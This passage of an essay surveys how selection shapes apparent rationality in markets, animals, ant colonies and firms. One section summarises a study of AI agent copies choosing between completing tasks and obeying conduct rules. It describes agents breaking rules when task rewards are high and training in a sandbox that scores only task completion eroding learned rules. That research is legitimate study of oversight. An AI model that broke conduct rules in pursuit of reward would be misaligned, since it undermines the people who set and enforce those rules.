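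Easley and colleagues also find that small errors can make such a Bayesian fail. If the true probability is 0.6 but the closest value on the list is 0.59, the Bayesian settles on 0.59. Its wealth relative to an informed trader's then halves about every 3,300 tosses, and in the long run it loses to any learner whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. A Bayesian with the correct list also vanishes from the market if it randomly gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight, because its beliefs never settle, even when these errors average zero.

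The market can also be slow to adjust when the coin changes. Suppose a Bayesian considers only 0.6 and 0.3 as possible chances of heads, and the true chance is 0.6 for 1,000 tosses and then becomes 0.3. The evidence for 0.6 is by then so strong that the Bayesian needs about 1,040 more tosses to consider both values equally likely again. The market with two non-learning bettors follows Bayes' rule, so its price would adjust just as slowly. This market optimizes well while the chance of heads stays the same, but the longer it stays the same, the longer the market takes to recover from a change.

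Easley and colleagues propose that individual traders add a tiny amount of weight to every possibility after each round. A trader who does this can recover much faster when the coin changes, and still has bounded regret with high probability if the coin stays the same. In a market of traders who never learn, outside income for the losers might have a similar effect.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, argues that less rational traders can persist indefinitely. In this model, disciplined traders profit from others' mistakes, while less rational traders benefit when disciplined traders keep prices accurate. Each group therefore does better when it is rare, and in one example the market settles with 37.5 percent of traders disciplined. Because Zhang assumes these payoffs rather than deriving them from trading or prices, the model is not a counterexample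 to the theorems for complete markets.

### Accuracy, patience and coherence

Both bettors in the original example are coherent maximizers, but if they are equally patient and the true chance of heads is 0.6, the second loses everything. Coherence gives little protection because it allows almost any beliefs. Blume and Easley note that every rule for forecasting the next outcome from past ones, however foolish, is consistent with some Bayesian's beliefs.

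Some traders also survive without being coherent maximizers, such as the program that always spends 60 percent on heads. In Blume and Easley's 1992 analysis, some rational investors lose to traders whose rules no rational investor would follow, even when both save at the same rate.

Blume and Easley also describe Scott Condie's work on traders who consider a set of probability distributions and judge each investment by the distribution under which it does worst. No single distribution explains all their choices, so they do not maximize expected utility. If the total amount of goods is the same in every outcome, they can survive alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs by holding safe investments that leave prices unaffected. If the total varies and the true distribution lies well inside their set, they vanish because other traders earn the reward for bearing the risk.

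In complete markets with finitely many traders and bounded resources, selection therefore favours accurate beliefs and patience over rationality in general. A coherent maximizer may lack both, and a trader that follows a fixed rule can behave as if it had them.

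## What evolution favours when all copies face the same risk

If all members of a species nest on low ground, a flood that drowns every nest there will wipe out the species, even if low ground is the better site in most years. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) modelled populations whose members share risks like this and found that selection can favour individuals who regularly choose the option that is less likely to succeed.

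### A population that divides its choices

Each individual in the model lives for one generation and chooses once between two actions, A and B. It chooses A with probability f, which it inherits from its only parent and passes on unchanged. In the simplest version, only one action succeeds in each generation, and it is the same action for everyone. Individuals who chose it leave m offspring, and the others leave none. The individuals need no intelligence, and Brennan and Lo note that they do not even need a nervous system.

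Suppose the environment rewards A in a random 80 percent of generations, and each success leaves two offspring. In a large population a share f of individuals chooses A. The population therefore grows by a factor of 2f when the environment rewards A and by 2(1 − f) when it rewards B. Its growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

growth rate = 0.8 × log(2f) + 0.2 × log(2(1 − f))

| Chance of choosing A | Individual's chance of success | Growth factor in A generations | Growth factor in B generations | Growth rate |
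|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 1.98 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 2.00 | 0 | Extinction |

Individuals do best by always choosing A, but a population that does so dies out in the first generation that rewards B, which arrives after five generations on average. Over 100 generations, 80 rewarding A and 20 rewarding B, a population in which 80% choose A and 20% choose B becomes about 235 million times as large. A population split 99% to 1% shrinks to less than a ten-billionth of its original size.

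Expected population size does not reflect this danger, just as expected returns did not for overconfident traders. After ten generations of always choosing A, a population has an expected size 110 times the original but an 89 percent chance of being extinct.

### Why matching is optimal

If the environment rewards A with probability p, the growth rate is

log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

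A small increase in f changes this by

p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f)

per unit of f. The expression is positive when f is below p, zero when f equals p, and negative when f is above p. The population therefore grows fastest if its members choose A exactly as often as the environment rewards it. The number of offspring, m, affects whether the population grows or shrinks, but not which f is best. The problem is the same as a Kelly bettor's, with individuals in place of money.

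Moving from 80/20 to 99/1 raises growth by about 24 percent in each A generation but cuts it by 95 percent in each B generation. Five typical generations include four A generations and one B generation, so after five generations the 99/1 population is about 12 percent as large as it would have been with an 80/20 split.

The mixture also has to exist within each family, because a family whose members all make the same choice eventually dies out. Suppose that 80 percent of individuals always choose A, the rest always choose B, and offspring copy their parents. The first generation in which only A works eliminates everyone who chooses B, and the next generation in which only B works eliminates everyone else.

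Psychologists call this pattern probability matching. People who guess the tosses of a biased coin often guess heads about as often as it comes up, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the likelier side. Brennan and Lo cite similar findings in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. Their model shows how selection could have produced the habit, but not that it did. Guesses in a laboratory don't affect how many offspring someone has, and Brennan and Lo acknowledge that selection favours no particular way of making such choices. Their explanation therefore holds only if people and animals bring an old habit to a new task.

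Exact matching also requires that unsuccessful individuals leave no offspring. Suppose instead that they leave one and successful individuals leave two. The growth factors are then 1 + f in A generations and 2 − f in B generations. If A is rewarded 80 percent of the time, the growth rate rises until f reaches 1, so always choosing A is best for the population too. Brennan and Lo suggest that such differences in payoffs may explain why experimenters do not always find matching.

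### When each individual faces its own risk

The result changes if each individual has its own independent 80 percent chance that A is the right action. In a large population, about 80 percent of those who choose A then succeed in every generation, and about 20 percent of those who choose B. The growth factor is the same each time:

2 × (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)) = 0.4 + 1.2f

This is largest when f is 1. A population that always chooses A multiplies by 1.6 per generation, a growth rate of 0.47, while the 80/20 population multiplies by 1.36, a rate of 0.31. Brennan and Lo prove that when risks are fully independent, selection always favours the action that gives an individual the most expected offspring. Independent failures do not threaten the whole population, so it gains nothing by dividing its choices.

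### Copies of an AI agent

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the model to copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to choose whether to send a document or withhold it. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only copies that took it produce further copies. The best share of copies to assign to the task again equals how often the environment rewards the task, which varies by situation and is zero where people never reward it.

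Brennan and colleagues measure other policies by their growth regret, which is how far a policy's growth rate falls below that of the best policy. It equals the KL divergence between the reward frequencies and the policy's choice frequencies, averaged over situations. In the 80/20 environment, the 99/1 mixture has a regret of 0.43. After 100 generations, a population with a regret of just 0.01 is about 37 percent as large as one following the best policy.

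The simulation compares three policies across 144 equally likely situations. Each situation has one number for how much is at stake in the task and another for how much is at stake in the rule. In the 60 situations where the most is at stake in the rule, people never reward the task.

A task-only agent always completes the task. An agent with fixed weights multiplies each stake by a constant and chooses the task with probability

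1 / (1 + e^−(a × task stakes − b × conduct stakes))

where a and b are the weights. A learning agent ignores the stakes and keeps a count for each situation. It uses the counting rule of the trader who started with no opinion about the coin, so it chooses the task with probability

(1 + times people rewarded the task) / (2 + times the situation arose)

| Policy | Growth regret | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
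| Task-only | Infinite | Dies out after 1.6 generations on average |
| Best fixed weights | 0.074 | Breaks a rule if the task is valuable enough |
| Learning | 0.005 after 20,000 generations | Approaches the reward frequencies |

If the weights are fixed and the task has any positive weight, a large enough reward will outweigh the rule. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, the best-fitting agent chooses the task more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4, even though people never reward that choice in those cases. Setting the task weight to zero avoids this, but the agent then neglects tasks that people usually want done.

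The comparison favours the learning agent by design, because the learning agent has a separate estimate for each of the 144 situations, while the fixed policy has only two adjustable numbers. Even so, the learning agent needs about nine encounters with each situation before its regret falls below the fixed policy's. After 20,000 generations in one simulated run, it still broke rules more often than the fixed policy in 20 of the 60 forbidden situations.

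A population can behave this way even if no individual agent learns, as in the market of bettors with fixed beliefs. Suppose many families of copies each have a fixed probability of choosing the task, and these probabilities are evenly spread at the start. Selection then makes the population's average choice follow the counting rule exactly.

### Later training that rewards only the task

An agent that has learned a rule from people may later train in a sandbox, a test environment whose automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Suppose it has met a forbidden situation N times among people, who never rewarded the task there. After n further encounters in the sandbox, its probability of breaking the rule is

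(1 + n) / (2 + N + n)

This reaches one half when n equals N, so doubling an agent's experience with people doubles the sandbox training needed to reverse it. But the first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one random copy at each encounter, an agent with 100 earlier encounters will probably break the rule within 12 sandbox encounters. With 1,000 earlier encounters, the figure rises only to 37, because the delay grows roughly with the square root of N.

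A learner that forgets has less protection. If it moves its probability 10 percent of the way towards the latest outcome each time, seven sandbox encounters are enough for it to break the rule more than half the time, however much experience it had with people.

A built-in prohibition cannot erode like this, but it can be wrong. If people reward the forbidden action 5 percent of the time, a population that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average.

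Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, in the simulated environment. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, while others used simple reinforcement learning on their own actions. Within each group, some trained only on the newest observation and others on random samples from their whole history. The main experiment ran for 20,000 generations with people, then 3,000 in a sandbox, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

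| Training target | Observations used | Regret before the sandbox | Forbidden choices after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the rewarded action | Whole history | 0.001 | 12% |
| Predict the rewarded action | Newest only | 0.13 | Over 99% |
| Repeat own rewarded actions | Whole history | 1.1 | Almost none |
| Repeat own rewarded actions | Newest only | 1.3 | 100% |

Only the network that predicted rewards and trained on its whole history came close to matching. The reinforcement learning networks moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often, because their training maximizes the expected reward of a single copy. Their regret was still rising when the phase with people ended. In the sandbox that followed, whether a network kept its earlier behaviour depended largely on its memory.

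Both kinds of network received the same information, so the environment alone does not determine whether an agent matches. The prediction that agents will match therefore seems more relevant to a process that copies and discards whole agents than to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Brennan and colleagues state that matching depends on their assumptions. If copies that wrongly choose the task keep a tenth of their usual offspring, the best share in the 80/20 environment rises from 80 to 89 percent. If they keep a fifth, it rises to 100 percent. If all copies have the same outcome in only half of generations and independent outcomes in the rest, the best share is about 88 percent. A platform rule that applies to every copy creates shared risk, while separate judgments by different users create independent risks, so real deployments probably fall in between.

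The model also leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators and includes no third option, such as asking for clarification. Its reward frequencies reflect the judgments of whoever does the selecting, which may not be good. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on a language model, but their evidence so far comes only from theory, simulations and small networks.

### Choices that go round in a circle

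Selection can also produce choices that seem to violate transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that this can happen because even an option that an animal does not choose affects its future, since it may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston) extended the argument to animals that gather food as fast as possible, where violations can arise because a current option may soon disappear.

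A simple example shows how future options can create a cycle. An animal eats three foods:

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Chance that it is in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 10 | 6 | 10% |
| Berries | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| Seeds | 2 | 1 | 100% |

Each habitat has only two of the foods. Whenever the animal is free, it takes one of the foods in reach, or waits a minute if there are none. What is in reach at one moment does not affect what is in reach at the next. The animal maximizes its long-run energy per minute.

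- **Nuts or berries:** Nuts give 5 more units of energy but take 4 more minutes. Food is scarce in this habitat, and the animal averages only 0.91 units per minute, so 4 minutes are worth about 3.6 units. It takes the nuts.
- **Berries or seeds:** Berries give 3 more units for 1 more minute. The animal averages 2.09 units per minute here, so it takes the berries.
- **Seeds or nuts:** Nuts give 8 more units for 5 more minutes, but the animal could gain 10 units by eating seeds in that time. It takes the seeds.

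The animal chooses nuts over berries, berries over seeds, and seeds over nuts. No utility function over the three foods fits these choices, but a utility function over long-run energy fits all of them. The animal loses nothing through its apparent inconsistency, because the value of its time differs between habitats. An observer who records only which food it takes will therefore wrongly conclude that its choices are incoherent.

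*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) points out that an option's value depends partly on the chooser's state, which makes rationality hard to test in animals.

Actual cycles seem uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) notes that analyses of human and animal choices have found relatively few violations of transitivity. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies consistently ranked females from genetically different lines, and that their choices led to more offspring.

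The theory shows that selection can favour apparent cycles in preferences, but an observed cycle is not by itself evidence that selection favoured it. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019) reports a cycle in roundworms' preferences among three odours at particular doses. The paper traces the cycle to the workings of individual sensory neurons, so it may be a by-product of how worms detect odours rather than a strategy that selection favoured.

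### The unit that grows and the unit that chooses

The foraging animal is a maximizer, but its aim is hard to see from its choices. With probability matching, the difficulty is deciding whether to describe the individual or the family as the maximizer. An individual's expected utility from a random mixture is a weighted average of its expected utilities from A and B, so a mixture can never be better than both. An individual that cares only about its own expected number of offspring should therefore always choose A. But for a family whose members all share the same risk, the 80/20 mixture is strictly better than either action alone. This split is consistent with the family maximizing its expected log size, even though its members' choices do not maximize their own expected offspring.

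Biologists disagree about how to describe this. According to Brennan and Lo, William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called such randomizing a form of altruism, because individuals seem to give up some of their success for the population. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen looked for a precise sense in which individuals act as maximizers. Brennan and Lo report that he proposed a different measure of fitness.

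Counting offspring relative to the population average shows how much the choice of measure matters. In the 80/20 population, a successful individual leaves 2 offspring when the average is 1.6 in an A generation, or 0.4 in a B generation. Its relative success is therefore 1.25 or 5. The expected values are

choosing A: 0.8 × 1.25 = 1

choosing B: 0.2 × 5 = 1

Both actions give an individual the same expected share of the next generation, so an individual that randomizes between them does maximize its expected share. But it would do equally well by always choosing A, so expected share does not explain why it randomizes. The explanation comes from the growth of its family.

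A single copy and the population of copies can therefore appear to maximize different things. A single copy of a matching agent succeeds 68 percent of the time when it could succeed 80 percent, yet over many generations the population grows as fast as the environment allows.

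## Experiments on consistent choice in ant colonies

Biologists have compared how consistently single ants and whole colonies choose when offered the same options. They have mainly studied *Temnothorax*, a genus of tiny ants that nest in acorns, hollow twigs and rock crevices. In some of these experiments, colonies chose more consistently than their individual members did.

### How a colony chooses a nest

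A colony of 50 to 200 acorn ants can live inside a single nutshell, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. These nests break easily. Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki (2024) explain in *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice* that when a nest breaks, about a quarter of the workers go out as scouts. Scouts prefer dark cavities with small entrances.

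A scout that finds a promising site waits before recruiting, and the better the site, the shorter the wait. It then leads one nestmate there, which biologists call a tandem run. If the follower also likes the site, it recruits others in the same way, so ants gather faster at better sites. Once the number of ants at one site reaches a threshold called the quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates one at a time and carry the rest of the colony there, which is much quicker.

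Site quality affects the colony's choice because each scout's readiness to recruit depends on the quality of the site it has found. No ant needs to know which sites the others have found. Similarly, the no-loss constraint makes a random trader's quotes depend on its private value.

### Adding a worse option

If a chooser has one utility function, adding a third option that is worse than the first two should not change its preference between them. Many animals fail this test. Honeybees and hummingbirds that like two sources of nectar equally may start to prefer one of them when an experimenter adds a worse third source, called a decoy.

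Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt (2009) gave 26 acorn ant colonies a choice between two artificial nests. Nest A was dark but had a large entrance, and nest B had a small entrance but was bright. The colonies split about equally. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest like B but even brighter, which might have made B look better by comparison. According to Scientific American, the decoys did not affect the colonies' choices.

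But a sample of 26 choices can reliably reveal only a large effect. If a decoy had raised B's true share from 50 to 65 percent, a standard test against an even split would have detected the change only about a quarter of the time.

In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011), Takao Sasaki and Pratt gave isolated workers and whole colonies the same kind of choice. A decoy changed the isolated workers' preference between two nests, but not the colonies'. Reviews, including the one in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026), still describe the difference this way, although the evidence on decoys seems to rest mainly on these two experiments from the same laboratory.

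### A race between nests

Pratt's explanation is that most ants in a colony know only one site, so they cannot make a misleading comparison. An isolated ant has to visit the sites itself and compare them.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested this explanation by timing decisions. Having two options rather than one should slow down a chooser that compares them, but speed up a chooser that evaluates each separately and picks the first to reach a threshold.

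As a simple model of the race, suppose that in any minute a good nest has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching its quorum, a poor nest 1 in 300 and a decoy 1 in 600, however long the colony has been searching.

| Nests available | Good nest wins | Poor nest wins | Decoy wins | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 100% | – | – | 100 minutes |
| Poor only | – | 100% | – | 300 minutes |
| Good and poor | 75% | 25% | – | 75 minutes |
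| Good, poor and decoy | 67% | 22% | 11% | 67 minutes |

The good nest is chosen three times as often as the poor one, with or without the decoy. The race also shortens the time to choose the poor nest far more than the time to choose the good one, because the poor nest can win only when it happens to be chosen quickly.

The colonies behaved much like this. They decided faster with two nests than with one. Colonies that chose the poor nest did so significantly faster than colonies offered only that nest, but there was no significant difference for the good nest. Isolated ants took longer with two nests than with one, which suggests that they were comparing the nests. Isolated ants and colonies chose the poor nest about equally often, in 16 and 18 percent of cases respectively.

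The race also helps explain the results of an experiment on choice overload, the tendency to choose worse when there are more options. Sasaki and Pratt offered ants either two nests or eight, half of them good in each case. Isolated ants did well with two, but with eight they chose good nests 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, as Science News reported. Colonies chose good nests 90 percent of the time whether they had two options or eight, according to Inside Science. In the simple race, four good nests and four poor ones give the same odds of a good choice as one of each.

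But a colony can choose inconsistently even if its ants assess each nest separately. Suppose nest A takes either 60 or 180 minutes to reach its quorum, with equal probability, and nest B always takes 120. If the colony chooses the nest that reaches its quorum first, it chooses each one half the time. Now suppose a third nest, the decoy, takes 90 minutes half the time and 300 otherwise. The colony still chooses A half the time, but it chooses B only a quarter of the time, because the decoy sometimes beats B when A is slow. It now chooses A twice as often as B, even though no ant has compared the nests.

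In any race where the nests do not affect each other's times, adding a decoy can reduce another nest's share of wins by no more than the decoy's own share. Colonies could therefore resist decoys partly because they rarely choose them.

### Whether scouts compare sites

Researchers disagree about how much the scouts compare nests. Elva Robinson and colleagues at the University of Bristol fitted rock ants with radio tags and gave colonies a choice between a poor nest nearby and a better one farther away. The colonies chose the better nest, although very few ants visited both repeatedly before settling. Of the ants that first visited the near nest, 41 percent later switched to the far one.

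An ant can switch nests without comparing them. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (2011) shows that colonies could choose as they do if each ant accepted any nest that met that ant's standard and otherwise kept searching. The poor nest would meet fewer ants' standards, so more ants would reject it and go on to find the better one.

Pratt told Milius, a reporter for Science News, that he was not convinced that ants never compare nests, because his own earlier tests had found evidence that they do. The 2018 timing results support him for isolated ants. An ant that forgot each nest as soon as it left would usually settle after fewer visits if it had two nests to choose from, but the isolated ants took longer. They evidently can compare nests, even if they seldom do within a colony.

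### Where single ants choose better

Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, tested accuracy rather than consistency by offering ants two nests that differed in brightness and varying the size of the difference. When the difference was small, colonies chose the darker nest more often than isolated ants did. When it was large, isolated ants did better. According to Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, isolated ants were right 90 percent of the time on the easiest choices, while colonies peaked at 80 percent.

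Pooling many opinions can explain the colonies' advantage on hard choices, but not their results on easy ones. If 15 ants each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 79 percent of the time. If each ant's chance were 90 percent, a majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but the colonies were right only 80 percent of the time.

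The difference arises because a colony can choose a nest before all its ants have assessed the options. Ants that have joined a site recruit others to it. Sasaki and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that this positive feedback amplifies small differences in quality but can also lock a colony into a poor choice. If several ants happen to find the bright nest early, they may reach a quorum there before support builds for the dark one. An isolated ant that visits both nests, by contrast, easily sees which is darker.

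Colonies may also use their time more sensibly than single ants. When two options are almost equal, little depends on the choice, so a rational chooser should decide quickly, but people tend to take longer. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) found that isolated rock ants also take longer when nests are similar, while colonies do not. The 2026 study of acorn ants, however, found that the features of the nests did not affect how long colonies took to choose.

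### Collectives that choose inconsistently

Other systems without a central decision-maker do fail the decoy test. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons. It feeds by growing a network of veins towards food. Beekman and Latty (2015) describe in *Brainless but Multi-Headed* how they used the slime mould to test whether only animals with nervous systems are vulnerable to decoys.

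Slime moulds' choices can also shift when a worse option is added. In a 2011 experiment, starved slime moulds chose between a food they liked and one they liked less. They chose the first food much more often once a third, even less attractive food was available, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*

The options must affect each other to produce this result, because in a race between independent options, adding one never improves another option's chance of winning. In the slime mould, this may happen through the veins, since those that carry more fluid grow thicker at the expense of others.

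Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) argue in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* that positive feedback alone can make a group's preferences shift. In their model, the chance of choosing the best option depends on how strongly members respond to one another, and the best strength depends on the number of options. If the strength stays fixed, adding an option changes the group's preferences. This seems a serious objection to any general claim that groups choose consistently because their members are ignorant. *Temnothorax* colonies also rely on positive feedback, so their consistency may depend on its strength and on the particular nests experimenters offered.

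A system can choose inconsistently and still recover well from a disturbance. Chris Reid and Beekman let slime moulds connect two food sources through a maze with 32,678 possible paths, only two of which were the shortest. The slime moulds often settled on a longer path. When the researchers blocked some routes and opened others, the slime moulds built a new connection and were more likely than before to find the shortest path. Beekman and Latty think this happened because slime moulds avoid the slime they leave behind, which steered them away from their first, longer route.

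Ant colonies' preferences also depend on their past. Sasaki and Pratt gave 26 colonies a series of choices between nests that differed only in entrance size. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports that 10 of the 26 preferred a nest with a small entrance to a darker nest with a larger one before this experience, and 17 did afterwards. No fixed utility function over entrance size and darkness fits both sets of choices. The colonies may have learned that entrance size was the more useful guide, which would make the change sensible.

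The experiment by Tyler and colleagues is harder to interpret. Over several days they made one nest darker and another brighter until the two were identical, and then forced the colonies to move. In a version where both nests had the same average brightness, 18 of the 25 colonies that settled in one nest chose the one that had improved. This could mean that colonies respond to trends, but the researchers could not rule out that the colonies relied on how the nests had looked the day before they became identical.

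### What the ants contribute

A scout is far more capable than a random trader because it judges several features of a nest, remembers where it is and decides whether to recruit other ants. Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010) report in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* that a single worker can make the colony's whole decision if it has access to all the options, although it is more prone to certain systematic errors than the colony.

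Some groups can choose consistently through a simpler mechanism. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) studied another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose workers differ in how good an option must be before they accept it. Suppose 100 workers have standards spread evenly from 1 to 100. An option of quality 70 gets 70 acceptances, and one of quality 60 gets 60. Adding an option of quality 30 changes neither number. The count of acceptances therefore works like a utility function for the group, even though each worker can only answer yes or no. This holds only if every worker judges every option and no worker influences another. A *Temnothorax* colony does not meet these conditions.

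The rules for recruiting and forming a quorum explain how a colony chooses a nest, but natural selection probably explains why those rules favour nests that suit ants. This complicates the comparison between colonies and isolated workers. Sasaki and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that workers rarely decide alone and did not evolve to do so. An isolated ant lacks the signals it normally relies on, so its errors do not show that selection tolerates inconsistent choice in animals that must decide for themselves.

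A colony can resist decoys without being a coherent maximizer. The decoy experiments did not test for preference cycles like those that can arise in majority votes or in a forager's choice of food. They also involved only one kind of decision, but a coherent maximizer must make consistent trade-offs between nests, food and everything else it chooses.

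## Evidence from a stock exchange and from firms

Gode and Sunder tested random traders in a simulated market and chose the traders' values and costs themselves. A real stock exchange is a harder test of how much a market's rules can explain. Firms offer a test of selection, because competition removes some and lets others grow.

### Random orders and real prices

*The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2003) compares a model of random trading with records from the London Stock Exchange. Traders there can place two main kinds of order. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in a queue until somebody trades with it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades at once at the best price in the queue. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and a trader who buys a share and immediately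 sells it loses that amount.

In the model, orders arrive at random. Buy limit orders are equally likely at any price below the best ask, and sell limit orders at any price above the best bid. Four averages describe the flow of orders:

- μ, the number of shares in market orders per unit of time
- α, the number of shares in limit orders per unit of price and time
- δ, the rate at which traders cancel limit orders
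- σ, the size of an order

An approximate analysis of the model gives a law for the average spread:

spread = (μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86 × (σδ/μ)^(3/4))

Market orders use up the queue and limit orders refill it, so doubling the flow of limit orders halves the spread. The second law, from simulations, concerns the price diffusion rate. If prices move like a random walk, this is the variance that they accumulate per unit of time:

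diffusion rate = k × μ^(5/2) × δ^(1/2) × σ^(−1/2) × α^(−2)

where k is a constant. Doubling the flow of limit orders cuts the diffusion rate to a quarter, and doubling the flow of market orders multiplies it by about 5.7.

Farmer and his coauthors derived both laws before looking at the data. The data covered 11 stocks over 434 trading days between August 1998 and April 2000, with about six million orders and cancellations. For each stock, they measured the four averages and used the laws to predict the spread and diffusion rate. They then compared the predictions with the actual values on a logarithmic scale, where a perfect prediction would give a slope of 1.

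| Quantity | Slope of actual against predicted values | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 96% |
| Price diffusion rate | 1.33 ± 0.25 | 76% |

These are strong results for a model without strategy, although each regression has only 11 points, one per stock. Real traders place most limit orders near the best prices, not evenly across all prices, so the researchers had to choose an arbitrary price window in which to measure α and δ. *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007) notes that the random model captures how the spread varies with order flow but does not predict the absolute size of the effects or the correct shape of the distributions.

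The model also makes prices too predictable. After a rise, its prices are more likely to fall than to rise again, so a trader could profit from betting on reversals more easily than in a real market. Farmer and colleagues point out that real orders tend to follow others of the same kind, which offsets the reversals. The auction's rules alone therefore do not explain why real prices are hard to predict.

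Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, distinguish the properties of a market that depend on its structure from those that depend on its traders' strategies. The spread seems to depend largely on structure once the flow of orders is known. But the orders come from real traders, who may have chosen them carefully. The model also doesn't explain why the flow of orders differs between stocks.

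This is not evidence of system-level optimization either. The model's traders have no private values or costs, so there are no gains from trade to measure, and nothing in the model pushes the spread towards a low value. The London data show that a market's rules can produce regular behaviour without strategic traders, but not whether that behaviour is efficient.

### Survival by luck and imitation

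The filter is easier to identify for firms, because a firm that keeps losing money eventually closes. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a firm needs only positive profits to survive this filter, not the largest possible profits. It has to do better than its actual competitors, possibly by luck.

He also doubted that maximizing profit could guide a firm's decisions under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. A manager can prefer a plan with a higher average profit or one with a smaller risk of loss, but neither is certain to earn more.

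Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If somebody moves the stations to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic shifts although nobody has changed route. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict the traffic without knowing how the travellers reason.

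The same can happen when wages rise. Suppose one type of firm makes a product with 10 workers and 10 machines, another makes the same amount with 5 workers and 18 machines, and each machine costs 1. At a wage of 1, the first type has lower costs (20 against 23), but at a wage of 2, the second type does (28 against 30). If the higher-cost firms then close, the industry will use fewer workers per machine even if no firm ever changes its methods.

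Long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand. A few pairs last this long because the number still playing falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of time. One would therefore need to know how many companies started at the same time as a century-old company before attributing its survival to good judgment.

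Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup on costs, rather than act at random. Imitation then corresponds to heredity, and innovation to mutation. Some innovation is accidental and happens when firms copy others poorly.

### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's objections

In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that a firm will prosper when its behaviour resembles the informed maximization of returns and lose resources when it does not, even if that behaviour comes from habit or chance. On this argument, economists may assume that surviving firms behave as if they maximized expected returns. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) calls this the extreme form of the argument, since Alchian expected selection to favour firms that were merely better than their rivals.

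The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the conclusion depended on several issues Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the dissertation as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximizers.

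Selection can spread a good method only if, among other requirements, the firms that profit from it keep using it as they grow. A firm that behaves at random may do the right thing this year and expand, but expanding does not make it more likely to do the right thing next year. Friedman's argument therefore works much better for firms that act from habit than for firms that act at random.

The entry of new firms also matters, because they can bring bad methods back. Suppose half of an industry's capacity uses a good method and half uses a bad one. Each year, the first kind of capacity grows by 10 percent and the second shrinks by 10 percent.

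| What firms do | Good method's share after ten years | Good method's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their method, with no entry | 88% | Near 100% |
| Pick a method at random every year | 50% | 50% |
| Keep their method, but new firms make up a tenth of capacity each year and half of them use the bad method | 75% | 79% |

The filter is equally strong in all three cases, but it achieves nothing without retention. When new firms keep entering, about a fifth of the industry always uses the bad method.

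Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, called the selection argument an informal "crutch" for theories based on optimization. Economists have since tried to prove versions of it. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, show that selection favours profit-maximizing firms in their models, but that the long-run behaviour of these markets does not match equilibrium models in which every firm maximizes profit.

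### Maximizers that are sure to fail

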